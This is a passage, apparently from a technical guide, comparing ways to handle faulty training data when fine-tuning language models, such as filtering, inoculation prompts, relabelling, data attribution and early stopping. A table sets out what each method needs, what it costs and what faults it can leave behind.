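Filtering is usually better for scattered faults that a person or model can recognise, because an unexpected prompt cannot bring back what was removed. Prompting is more useful when removing the fault would also remove what the developer wants to teach. The two also work well together, since a strict filter can supply the clean group that stratified inoculation needs.

The table compares the remedies. All of them except the corrective prompt require the developer to train or retrain the model.

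| Remedy | What the developer needs to know about the noise | Main cost | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective prompt | A description of the fault, or at least of the good behaviour | An instruction in every request | Most of a fault that the training answers taught directly |
| Inoculation prompt | A description that brings out the fault before training | A new training run for each wording | A fault that returns under similar prompts, and sometimes a weaker desired trait |
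| Different prompts for clean and suspect examples | A small group of examples that are almost certainly clean | Careful checking of that group | A fault that the inoculation prompt still triggers |
| Filtering | How to recognise a faulty example | Rating every example, and losing some good ones | Faults that the filter misses or that every example shares |
| Relabelling or rewriting | Which answers are wrong and what the right ones are | Several model replies per example, or an expert's time | Mistakes and habits of whoever writes the new answers |
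| Data attribution | Examples of the trained model's bad behaviour | Access to the weights, and new scores for each model | Harm from the many examples with less influence |
| Dilution with clean data | The subjects in which the fault occurs | Enough clean examples on those subjects | A fault that appears when a prompt resembles the bad data |
| Later clean training | The subjects in which the fault occurs | From about a hundred to many thousands of clean examples | A smaller fault of the same kind, which more bad data may revive |
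| Stopping early | Nothing, if good tests exist | Repeated testing during training | Simple patterns learned early, and a less complete desired trait |
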